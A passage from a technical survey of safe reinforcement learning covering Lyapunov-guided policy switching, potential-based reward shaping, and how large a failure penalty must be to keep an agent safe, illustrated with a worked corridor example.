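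The guarantee holds because the algorithm can accept only a limited number of updates. If the first accepted value is −10 and each later one must be at least 0.1 higher, the algorithm can accept at most 100 updates before the value would reach zero. After the last accepted update, only the known policy acts, and it reaches the goal with at least its usual probability. The algorithm can also let the learned policy act after a failed update, with a probability that shrinks at every step. The expected number of these exceptions is finite, so the guarantee still holds.

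An agent that switches between two policies may never reach the goal, even if each policy would reach it alone. For example, if one policy goes round an obstacle clockwise and the other anticlockwise, the agent may keep turning back and never get past it. Perkins and Barto avoid this problem by making every action lower the same Lyapunov function L, while Osinenko and colleagues limit the number of switches.

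In six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each, the new agent matched or beat the final performance of six standard algorithms and generally learned much faster. It did so even though Osinenko and colleagues had tried to pretrain those algorithms to the known policy's level. When balancing an inverted pendulum, it came close to the best performance in well under 20,000 steps, while soft actor-critic needed about 80,000.

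The main weakness for safe learning is the assumption that the known policy can reach the goal from every state. In the corridor, the learned policy could take the agent from cell 2 to cell 1, from which no policy can reach the goal. The guarantee also doesn't limit how long the agent takes to get there.

### Allowing temporary increases

Another way to exclude fewer good policies is to let the Lyapunov function rise for a few steps. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) requires only that a weighted average of the function's next M values be below its current value, with weights that average at least 1. Suppose M = 2 and the function goes from 10 to 12 and then to 6. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the average is ½ × (0.4 × 12 + 1.6 × 6) = 7.2, which is below 10, so the sequence meets the condition even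 though the function rises at first.

On the linear system 2x + u, an older one-step method guarantees stability only for γ above 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowers this limit to 0.623, and longer averages bring it closer to the true limit of 1/3.

Long and colleagues also tested neural network policies already trained to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart. They added a learned correction to each policy's value function and checked the average over 15 or 20 steps. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled pendulum states for three learning algorithms, and at all 1,000,000 cart states for two. They left out a small region around the goal to allow for steady-state error.

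Training policies and Lyapunov functions together, then formally checking the condition over whole regions, gave stronger evidence. For the pendulum, the size of the region with guaranteed stability rose from 42.9 with a one-step test to 89.6 with a three-step test. For a simulated quadrotor, the gain was only 10%, and formal checking took longer with more steps. Under the multi-step test, the state may leave the region temporarily before it converges, so the region need not be a safe set.

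### Learned Lyapunov functions

A neural network can learn a Lyapunov function during training, with penalties whenever the function is negative, fails to decrease from one state to the next, or is not zero at the goal. Each new policy changes which states follow which, so the network can learn incorrectly from data collected under older policies. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, make the function depend on the action as well as the state. They can then reuse old data by using the action the current policy would take in the next state.

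Gill and Constantiescu compared five algorithms on a simulated pendulum over ten seeds. This version of soft actor-critic earned the highest reward and converged in the fewest steps. In the trajectory they plot, it also settled closest to upright. The learned function still rose at a few states, and they offer no theoretical guarantee and no test on a real robot. Early in training, the state often does not approach the goal at the required rate. *MSACL* (2025) addresses this related problem by labeling whether each sequence does, and it trains the function on several steps at a time.

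The network's architecture also matters. If a learned function has a dip away from the goal, an agent that must lower the function gets stuck there, because every small move out of the dip raises it. *PolarNet* (2026) proves that, for one class of systems, a valid Lyapunov function has exactly one point where its slope is zero. It introduces a network that always has this property, unlike common networks. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) instead builds the function as a quadratic form whose coefficients vary with the state.

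A learned Lyapunov function that meets its conditions at every sampled state may still violate them between samples. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes this lack of a guarantee as an important challenge for learned functions. *Hyperlyve* (2026) addresses it by dividing the state space into pieces and checking them in parallel, using the exact nonlinear dynamics. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) provides a weaker guarantee that holds with a certain probability and needs only a finite number of samples.

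*Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) derives a stability certificate from estimated decreases in a learned function, but the proof assumes a fixed policy, so each policy update can invalidate the certificate. Safe exploration needs a separate guarantee. The guarantee from Perkins and Barto's restriction on actions holds during both exploration and policy updates, because their proof covers any sequence of allowed actions. However, their method requires a correct Lyapunov function L from the start.

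## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Westenbroek and colleagues added a term to the cost that would have left the best policy unchanged if it had included the discount factor γ. With γ included, a term of this form lets a designer reward progress towards the goal without giving the agent a reason to do something else.

### Rewarding progress without charging for retreat

Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right. Each step right then earns 2, and each step left still earns −1. From cell 4, walking to the goal earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, while going back and forth between cells 4 and 5 forever earns 2 − 0.9 + 1.62 − 0.73 + ⋯ ≈ 5.79. The agent therefore never enters the goal. Any bonus above about 2.41 has this effect.

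Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a case from 1998 in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were teaching a simulated bicycle to ride to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The problem has recurred in rewards that language models write. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. Giving each bonus only once stops it from accumulating, but the bonus can still change which route the agent prefers.

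### Why the added rewards cancel

The remedy is to charge for retreat exactly what progress pays. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each move from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over three steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

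Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. After N steps, the sum is γ^NΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and nothing the agent does can affect it. The value of every policy therefore changes by the same amount:

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

The best policy stays the best, and a policy that was within 0.1 of it is still within 0.1.

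In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so it is −4 in cell 2 and 0 in cell 6. The steps right from cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 then earn an extra 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1. With step costs included, the walk from cell 2 is worth −3.439 + 4 = 0.561.

Staying in cell 3 also earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3, but this doesn't increase the agent's total. From cell 3, the agent will collect shaping rewards worth 3 in total, whatever it does. If it stays for a step, it receives 0.3 now and the 3 a step later, when it is worth only 2.7.

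Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged in every task. A designer who knows the transition probabilities may find other additions that leave it unchanged, but one who doesn't know them can rely only on this form.

### The best potential is the answer itself

If Φ is the optimal value function V*, the best policy has a shaped value of zero in every state. The shaped reward for a single action is then r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so an agent that maximizes only its next shaped reward acts optimally. In cell 4, the shaped reward is 0 for going right, −0.81 for staying and −1.539 for going left.

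That includes falling. In cell 2, going left towards the drop scores 0 and going right scores −1.539.

A designer who knew V* would not need to train the agent, so in practice Φ is an estimate. Ng and colleagues tested two kinds of estimate in 1999. In a grid where each move went as intended 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, they set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, because the agent gets about 0.8 cells closer per step. They also tried half that potential. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. There, Φ was roughly minus the estimated number of steps for the whole task, multiplied by the share of the task remaining. These potentials substantially shortened learning.

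### Shaping as a choice of initial values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent can get the same benefit without any shaping reward. If one agent receives the shaping reward and starts with estimates of zero, and another receives no shaping reward but starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in state s, then given the same experiences, every update changes both agents' estimates by the same amount.

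Suppose each agent goes right from cell 4 for the first time. The update depends on the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate:

- with shaping: −1 + 1.1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.1
- with initial values: −1 + 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 0.1

By induction, the two sets of estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their estimates therefore works the same way with either set. Such rules include the greedy policy and the usual ways of adding random exploration to it. If the estimates are stored in a table, the designer can fill it in with Φ at the start instead of shaping the reward. A neural network has no such table, and Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be useful there.

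The equivalence also shows how a potential can slow learning. Koenig and Simmons found that an agent with optimistic estimates searches efficiently, while Wiewiora points out that estimates below the true values can make the first search for the goal exponentially long.

Minus the distance to the goal is a bad potential in a long corridor. Twenty cells from the goal, using it is equivalent to starting with an estimate of −20 for every action. At γ = 0.9, staying put forever has a return of −10. If a greedy agent tries staying first, its estimate for staying rises above −20 and it never tries anything else, even though walking to the goal has a return of −8.78. The designer can prevent this by using the discounted return of the walk, −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ) for a distance d, as the potential. Both potentials leave the best policy unchanged, but as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based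 Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, this guarantee does not extend to the speed of learning.

### The potential where the episode ends

When an episode ends after N steps, the term γ^NΦ(s_N) does not vanish. The agent influences when and in which state the episode ends, so this term can change the best policy.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The agent therefore chooses the first state, which has no reward of its own, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

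Grześ solves this by setting the potential of every terminal state to zero, so the shaping reward on the last move subtracts the potential the agent had built up. Leaving out that reward wouldn't work, because the potential of the state just before the end would be left over instead of the terminal state's. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) still gives zero terminal potential as the only requirement on Φ when episodes are finite.

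In the corridor, the goal already has a potential of zero, but the drop is six cells from the goal and so has a potential of −6. These are the values from cell 2:

| | Fall into the drop | Walk to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −1.9 | −3.439 |
| Shaping with Φ = −6 at the drop | −2.76 | 0.561 |
| Shaping with Φ = 0 at the drop | 2.1 | 0.561 |

With a potential of −6 at the drop, falling incurs an extra penalty of 0.81 × (−6) = −4.86 that the designer never chose. This lowers the value of a fall from −1.9 to −6.76, before subtracting the starting potential that both routes share. The agent now walks to the goal, and the designer may conclude that shaping has made it safe.

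With the potential set correctly, the slide from cell 1 into the drop earns a shaping reward of 5. Falling is again ahead by 1.539, as it was without shaping. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy whether or not that policy is safe.

The designer also can't rely on the accidental penalty. Suppose the designer adds 30 to every potential, including those at the drop and the goal. Before the starting potential is subtracted, falling is then worth −1.9 + 0.81 × 24 = 17.54 and walking is worth −3.439 + 0.6561 × 30 = 16.24, so the agent falls again. Adding the constant favors falling because the agent collects it sooner that way. Grześ shows that without discounting, giving all terminal states the same potential does no harm.

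Grześ says the potential should be zero wherever an episode stops, even if a time limit stops it in a state that is not terminal in the task itself. This is right if the learning algorithm adds no value for what would follow the cutoff. If it treats the cutoff as a truncation and bootstraps from the last state, the potential should keep its usual value. Suppose time runs out as the agent enters cell 3. The shaping reward includes 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7. The shaped value of cell 3 is −2.71 + 3 = 0.29, so bootstrapping adds 0.9 × 0.29 = 0.261. The total is −2.439, which is 0.9 times the ordinary value of −2.71. Setting the potential to zero while still bootstrapping would make the total 2.7 too high.

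### A stop action with a known value

Some agents decide when to end the episode. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (Russo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that gathers noisy measurements, for example to find where a region's soil holds the most copper, and then stops and gives an answer. Each measurement gives a reward of −1, and stopping gives a reward of λr, where r is the probability, given the evidence so far, that the agent's best answer is good enough, and λ sets how much a good answer is worth.

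Ordinarily the agent would have to learn what stopping is worth and compare that with continuing. Russo and colleagues instead reward each measurement with

−1 + λ × (r after the measurement − r before it).

The changes in r add up to the final r minus the initial r, so the best policy is the same as before. Stopping is now worth zero in every situation, and the agent should continue only if its best measurement has a positive value. Suppose λ is 100 and r is 0.80. A measurement that raises r to 0.83 on average has a shaped reward of 2, so it is worth taking. If it raised r only to 0.805, the reward would be −0.5, and the agent should stop unless it expects later measurements to make up for the loss.

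This is potential-based shaping with Φ = λr and no discounting. The agent receives λr for stopping and moves to a terminal state with zero potential, so the shaping reward for stopping is −λr and the two cancel. The method is restrictive because the agent must be able to calculate the reward for stopping in every situation. Russo and colleagues' practical algorithm estimates r with a neural network and still learns a separate value for stopping. A robot that must judge whether it is safe to end a task would also have difficulty calculating this reward.

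### When shaping speeds up learning

The invariance theorem does not imply that shaping speeds up learning. One explanation for why it can is that shaping brings useful feedback closer to the decision it concerns. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the reward horizon. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state the best policy visits, comparing plans of H steps is enough to find the best first action. The best plan's return must also exceed the others' by enough, relative to the randomness of the returns, to be detected in a reasonable number of trials.

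Their algorithm tries every plan of length H from a state, settles on the best first action there, and moves on to the states that action leads to. If there are A actions and each can lead to at most k different states, the number of plans is at most

k^(H−1) × A^H.

With three actions and two possible outcomes for each, this gives 3 plans for a horizon of 1, 108 for a horizon of 3 and 3,888 for a horizon of 5. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the horizon, but it doesn't depend on the total number of states, because the algorithm ignores those that a good policy rarely visits. It grows more slowly than the square of the number of states that remain.

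In the corridor with an arrival reward, an agent in cell 2 has to look four actions ahead to see any reward, which means comparing 81 action sequences. If Φ is the optimal value function, the agent has to compare only three actions.

A rough potential can give a more confusing result. Let Φ again be minus the distance to the goal, with zero at the drop. An agent in cell 2 that looks one action ahead goes right, which is worth 1.3. If it looks two actions ahead, it heads for the drop, because the fall earns a shaping reward of 5 and makes that path worth 4, while two steps right are worth 2.38. Three steps right are still worth only 3.27. A fourth step reaches the goal and raises the value of going right to 4.729. The best policy is safe here and the shaping is correct, yet an agent that looks only two or three actions ahead walks into the drop. A designer who cares about safety during training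 should therefore check the potential near failure as well as near the goal.

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so it leaves the action gap unchanged and cannot work by making the best action stand out more. Sowerby and colleagues recommended a large action gap, but they also recommended minimising a measure of the horizon, which is closer to what shaping does. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes among its mechanisms a shorter effective horizon and a reduction in how much of the state space the agent has to search.

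The choice of states to explore is easiest to see in R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment and assumes that unfamiliar states are as good as any state could be. Grześ shows that where such an agent explores depends on the potentials of unfamiliar states but not on those of familiar ones. The potentials of unfamiliar states should be non-negative, so that the agent stays optimistic, and higher in more promising states. An earlier analysis had required Φ to be at least as high as the true value everywhere, but Grześ traces this requirement to an algebra error.

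Experiments support the idea of a shorter horizon, though not always strongly. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a shorter reward horizon sped up learning in a grid with random moves and in a two-legged walking task. In 2023, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping rewards, but the results depended much less on the size of the added rewards. This fits the theorem, since doubling Φ, unlike doubling an ordinary bonus, never changes the best policy.

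### Potentials that change during training

If good potentials resemble the optimal values, the agent's own value estimates are an obvious candidate. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the current estimates as Φ, so the potential improves as the agent learns. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* also revises its potential throughout training.

The best policy can stay the same when the potential changes, because the additions still cancel if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the one added when it entered. Many algorithms break this condition by storing old experiences and learning from them again. Suppose the agent entered cell 4 when its potential was −2, and the program stored the shaped reward. The potential later changes to −1, and the agent leaves cell 4 under the new value. The entry added 0.9 × (−2) and the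 exit subtracts 0.9 × (−1), which leaves −0.9 as a penalty for passing through cell 4. Storing only the original reward and recalculating the shaping reward each time the experience is used avoids the mismatch.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods whose rewards adapt during training. It separates methods that add to the task's reward from those that replace it, and examines which guarantees still hold with stored experience, bootstrapping and reward rescaling. Bahrpeyma identifies the relationship between the speed of shaping changes and the learner's stability as an unresolved problem. If a potential closely follows the agent's estimates, it also picks up the errors in them.

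### A test in safe learning

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies shaping to a safety cost instead of the task's reward. Its method trains one policy to pursue the task and a backup policy to avoid breaking a safety rule. The backup takes over when the proposed action is too risky. In the shaping test, the agent moved around a 15-by-15 grid where one move in ten could go astray. If it entered a certain kind of cell, it had to stay there for one more step, and a small automaton tracked whether it complied.

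They tried two potentials, both functions of the automaton's state:

- Value-based: value iteration on the automaton gives higher potentials to states closer to a violation, so approaching one adds to the cost.
- Cycle-based: the potential is the number of steps needed to return to the automaton's initial state, and is infinite once the rule is broken.

The value-based potential made learning slightly less stable and led to a suboptimal result, while the cycle-based potential made learning more stable and led to the optimum. The difference was larger for a simpler method that subtracts a weighted safety cost from the reward. With that method, the value-based potential made the policy collapse to one that was as safe as possible but received no reward, while the cycle-based potential improved both safety and reward.

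The theorem concerns the best policy, not whether training finds it, so the collapse does not contradict it. Wiewiora's equivalence suggests one possible cause. A high potential near violations is equivalent to starting with high cost estimates there, which may keep the agent away from those states for too long to learn that many are harmless. Goodall and Belardinelli blame the weighting, since small shifts in the cost can upset the balance between safety and reward.

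Shaping a safety cost also shifts every estimated cost by the potential, so a safety filter that uses the estimate as a probability of failure must first undo the shift.

The success of the cycle-based potential is harder to attribute to shaping alone, because some of the improvement may come from a harsher penalty for failure. The potential is infinite at a violation, which breaks Grześ's rule for terminal states, as the −6 at the drop did in the corridor, and in theory makes the penalty for a violation infinite. A run with the same potential set to zero at violations would separate the two effects. The test also covered only one grid.

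## How large a penalty for failure must be

A penalty for failure can enter the reward by accident, through the potential of a terminal state, but it's safer to choose one deliberately. In the corridor with step costs and γ = 0.9, falling from cell 2 has a value of −1.9, while walking to the goal has a value of −3.439, because falling ends the step costs sooner. A penalty p applied on entering cell 0 arrives with the second action, so it is discounted once and lowers the value of falling to −1.9 − 0.9p. The agent walks to the goal if p is above 1.539/0.9 = 1.71.

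### Why step costs favour early failure

The longer the route to the goal, the more the agent saves by failing early. At γ = 0.9, the penalty would have to exceed 5.13 if the goal were ten steps from cell 2 instead of four, and 8.94 if it were fifty steps away. A penalty of 9 is enough for a corridor of any length, because the final step cost of 1 plus the penalty equals the discounted cost of walking forever. The general limit is γ/(1 − γ) times the step cost, which is 99 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the required penalty has no limit, and a goal fifty steps away needs a penalty above 48.

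When the penalty is exactly γ/(1 − γ), failing is worth the same as never arriving, so the agent ranks policies as it would under an arrival reward and seeks risk in the same way. In the staircase example, the safe route takes four actions and the shortcut works with probability 0.8. If a missed shortcut ends in failure instead of leaving the agent stuck, the agent still takes the shortcut at a penalty of 9 and switches to the safe route only above 12.2. If the shortcut failed only 1% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 244 for the agent to choose the safe route.

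### Safe value functions

Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty is enough in deterministic systems, where an agent can avoid failure with certainty. They compare two problems. The constrained problem is to find the highest return among policies that never fail from any state in the viability kernel. The penalised problem drops this constraint and instead subtracts a penalty p from the return when the agent fails, discounted to the time of failure. They call the penalised problem's value function safe if every optimal policy for that problem also solves the constrained problem.

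Their test for this, the zeroth-order condition, compares the best outcome outside the kernel with the worst inside it:

R_out + γ × (highest penalised value outside) < R_in + γ × (lowest constrained value inside).

R_out is the highest reward for any action that leaves the kernel or starts outside it, and R_in is the lowest reward for any action that stays inside. If the condition holds, leaving the kernel is always worse than staying, so no optimal policy leaves.

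To show that a penalty can enforce this condition, they assume that an agent outside the kernel fails within T_f steps, whatever it does. It can't postpone the penalty any further, so raising p by 1 lowers every value outside the kernel by at least γ^(T_f). The constrained values inside do not depend on p at all. A large enough penalty therefore satisfies the condition, and so does any larger one. In discrete time, their threshold is

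p* = [ R_U (1 − γ^(T_f + 1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γ^(T_f).

- R_U is the highest reward available outside the kernel. The first term is meant to cover everything the agent could collect before it fails.
- (R_out − R_in)/γ covers the immediate gain from leaving.
- V_min is the lowest value inside the kernel under the best safe policy. The worse the safe option, the larger the penalty.
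- Dividing by γ^(T_f) makes up for the discount on a penalty that may arrive T_f steps late.

The last factor can dominate. At γ = 0.9, it multiplies the bracket by 2.9 if failure takes 10 steps and by 194 if it takes 50. At γ = 0.5, it multiplies the bracket by 1,024 if failure takes 10 steps.

A higher discount factor does not always reduce the required penalty, though. In a continuous-time example, a robot takes 5 time units to drive the length of a shelf and 1 to fall off it. It receives −1 per unit of time on the shelf, nothing once it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while falling. If rewards shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) over 0.2 time units, the penalty must exceed 59. If they shrink by that factor over 1 unit, the threshold falls to 4.4, but over 10 units it rises again to 5.4, because the negative rewards on the shelf count for longer. A slower fall has a larger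 effect. If the fall took 5 units instead of 1, the threshold of 4.4 would become 295.

### What the formula gives in the corridor

In the corridor, T_f is 1, every reward is −1 and V_min is −3.439. The formula gives (−1.9 + 0 + 3.439)/0.9 = 1.71. This matches the direct calculation only by coincidence, because in this model the agent takes one more action in cell 0, with another reward of −1, and receives the penalty then. Falling from cell 2 therefore has a return of −2.71 − 0.81p, so any penalty above 0.729/0.81 = 0.90 is enough. The formula's threshold is almost twice as large as necessary.

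The extra penalty comes from comparing cell 1 with the worst cell in the kernel. At p = 1.2, the zeroth-order condition fails because cell 1 has a value of −2.98, which is higher than cell 2's −3.439. But an agent in cell 2 chooses between cell 1 and cell 3, and it goes right to cell 3 because that cell's value is higher still, at −2.71.

With negative step rewards, the formula can also give a threshold that is too low. The proof bounds the reward before failure by T_f + 1 steps of reward R_U, but if R_U is negative, an agent that fails sooner collects fewer of these negative rewards and can exceed the bound. Suppose the slide from cell 1 takes five steps, and the agent can also jump from cell 2 straight into the drop. The formula gives −2.1, which would mean no penalty is needed, yet jumping beats walking unless p exceeds 1.71. Replacing a negative R_U with zero in the first term repairs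 the bound and gives a threshold of 5.8 here. The main claim, that some finite penalty is enough, is unaffected.

### Rewards that keep the penalty small

The designer can often reduce the required penalty by changing the other rewards. Massiani and colleagues computed the required penalty, with γ = 0.6, for a simulated satellite that has to hold a certain distance from a planet. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range.

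| Reward | Penalty used to make the values safe |
|---|---|
| 1 at rest at the target distance, 0 elsewhere | Any above 0 |
| 1 near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, and minus the thrust squared | 136 |

The second reward also gives a positive reward to a satellite that passes the target too fast to be saved. The third gives a negative reward to a satellite that is still safe, so some states inside the kernel become worth less than states outside it. Rewards that are positive inside the kernel and negative outside it never raise the threshold. An arrival reward is of this kind, which is why the agent in the corridor walked to the goal without any penalty for failure.

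The penalty can also be smaller if it is applied earlier. If the designer of the corridor penalises entering cell 1 instead of cell 0, the threshold falls from 1.71 to 1.539. The reduction is much larger when failure is slow, but the designer has to recognise a doomed state before the agent fails.

### Where the theorem stops

Many physical models have no limit T_f. One example is the system whose next state is 2x + u, now with the push u limited to between −1 and 1, and with failure at |x| ≥ 9. The kernel is the range from −1 to 1, since at x = 1 the strongest push only just holds the state in place. The agent can delay failure for 13 steps from 1.001 and for 23 steps from 1.000001. At γ = 0.9, discounting leaves 25% and 9% of the penalty, respectively. Closer to the edge it leaves almost nothing, so no finite penalty satisfies the zeroth-order condition everywhere. Massiani and colleagues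 argue that such models are misleading near the edge. A standard model of walking, for example, allows falls that take infinitely many steps, while real falls are quick.

The theorem also requires zero tolerated risk. In their two-action example, the agent can stay safe for a reward of 0 or take a reward of 1 and fail one step later. With γ = 0.1, failing has a discounted risk of 0.1. If the permitted risk is 0.01, the best policy takes the reward with probability θ = 0.1. Under a penalty p, however, the expected return is

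θ(1 − 0.1p).

The agent does best by always failing when p is below 10 and by never failing when p is above 10. At exactly 10, every θ is equally good, including certain failure, so no penalty makes the right policy the only optimal one. The corridor with a cost budget of 0.09 has the same problem. A penalty of 1.71 makes falling and walking equally good, but the reward doesn't favor falling one time in ten over any other rate.

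Finally, the theorem applies to exact solutions. Updating a neural network's value estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, so a penalty outside the kernel can alter the estimates inside it. It is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

Some common algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, add a reward for acting randomly, with a weight called the temperature. The best policy for that objective gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that a finite penalty can still make the most likely action safe in every state of the kernel, so the designer can deploy the policy that always takes that action. If an unsafe action is worth 5 less than a safe one, the odds of choosing it are about 1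 to 148 at a temperature of 1 and 1 to 12 at a temperature of 2, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature.

Once a penalty is above its threshold, it no longer affects the values inside the kernel, and the agent will walk along the edge of a cliff if that is the shortest way. By contrast, an agent rewarded for randomness prefers states where many actions are safe, so it keeps its distance from the edge. In experiments on a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, policies trained at higher temperatures withstood more noise in their actions, over 100 test episodes per temperature. They also performed worse at the task, and at high temperatures some hoppers learned to stand still.

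### What large penalties do to training

An enormous penalty would work in theory, but it causes two problems in training. The first is numerical. With a penalty of 1,000 in the corridor, cell 1 is worth −1,001, while cells 2 to 5 are worth between −3.439 and −1. The values span about 1,000, so a network whose errors are 0.1% of that range is off by about 1. In cell 2, going right is better than staying by only 0.656, so the error can hide the difference. With a penalty of 5, the same relative error would be about 0.005.

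The second problem is that a large penalty can discourage the agent from moving while it is still exploring. Suppose random actions give the agent a 2% chance of falling each time it passes a hazard. A penalty of 1,000 then averages 20 per pass, twice the total discounted penalty for standing still forever at γ = 0.9. Standing still is the better choice until the agent explores less, but while it stands still it collects no data about the route.

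*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes this effect in constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm that takes a cost limit instead of a penalty. Lowering the limit, which is like raising the penalty, reduced failures but made the policy more conservative. At a limit of 0.01, the agent learned not to move.

Penalties can also accumulate if failure does not end the episode. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal worth 10, with a penalty of 10 for each step it spent in collision with an obstacle. Driving across the 40 cm obstacle takes 20 steps at the robot's speed, for a total penalty of at least 200. Over ten seeds, ordinary soft actor-critic learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle reliably. With the same rewards and a safety filter that kept it out of the obstacle,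 it did learn to reach the goal. The penalties collected in the obstacle are therefore the likely reason it failed without the filter.

These results favour the smallest penalty that works, but its size varies between tasks. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) multiplies a safety cost by a weight, and when the cost of falling into a hole was reduced to 2, the weight had to rise to get similar results. Only the product of the weight and the cost matters, relative to the other rewards. Some designers avoid choosing a number and end the episode at a violation instead, which works as a penalty only if the agent would have earned a positive total reward by continuing.

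### Learning the penalty from experience

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose a way for the agent to set its own penalty. Their theory covers undiscounted tasks with random outcomes, in which unsafe states end the episode. Since failure may be unavoidable there, they call a policy safe if it makes the probability of failure as low as possible. Their Minmax penalty replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state with

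min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C }.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D, the diameter, is the longest average time to the end of an episode, taken over all states and all policies that are certain to end it. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices matter. It is the smallest nonzero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending safely. C is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as the outcome depends more on chance.

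Their example is a chain with a reward of −1 per step, where one action leads to the goal in two steps and the other leads straight to an unsafe state. The first action has the second's effect with probability p, and C is 1 − 2p. The Minmax penalty is −2 at p = 0, −4 at p = 0.25 and −10 at p = 0.4. When the agent has less control, choosing the safer action reduces its risk by less, so the penalty must be larger to make that choice worthwhile.

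They also state that any weaker penalty always leads to an unsafe policy, but this claim is too strong. In the corridor without discounting, the longest episode is five steps (from cell 5 down to the drop), so the Minmax penalty is −5. With a weaker penalty of −4 for entering the drop, the agent already walks from cell 2, because falling is worth −5 in total and walking is worth −4. Like the formula for safe value functions, the Minmax penalty is better read as a sufficient size than as the smallest one.

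D and C are hard to measure, so the practical algorithm uses the agent's own value estimates. It sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest estimates so far. If these are 1 and −3, entering an unsafe state gives a reward of −4. The algorithm leaves out C, on the grounds that each accidental failure lowers the estimates and so raises the penalty. The penalty can only grow, so a single bad estimate early in training can leave it permanently too large.

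Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested fixed penalties from 0 to −5 on a grid with lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's moves. Small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Over ten runs, the learned penalty led to far fewer failures than an ordinary algorithm. It also led to fewer failures than two algorithms designed for constraints, including CPO, even with their cost limits set to zero. Its returns were lower, partly because the robot took longer routes.

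However, the ordinary algorithm kept the reward of −1, and the experiments on the harder task did not include a larger fixed penalty. The result shows that −1 was too small, but not that the learned penalty is better than a well-chosen constant. The method also depends on failure ending the episode. When collisions did not end the episode, the agent was still safer than the others during training but struggled to earn rewards.

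### Barrier-inspired shaping

A penalty at the moment of failure tells the agent nothing about how close it came on other occasions. Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, add a term that changes as the agent approaches a limit. They choose a function h that is positive within the limits and negative outside them, and add to each step's reward

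(rate of change of h) + κh,

where κ is a positive constant. In control theory, keeping this sum at zero or above at all times guarantees that the system stays within the limits. Here it is only a reward, so the agent can still break the limits if something else pays better.

For limits of −1 and 1, one choice is h = 1 − s², where s might be a joint's angle. With κ = 1, a joint at 0.9 moving outwards at 0.5 per second receives −0.71, and one moving inwards at the same speed receives 1.09. A plain penalty on position would treat the two alike. A second choice of h uses exponentials, which are nearly flat well inside the limits and steep beyond them, so the agent can move freely in the middle of the range.

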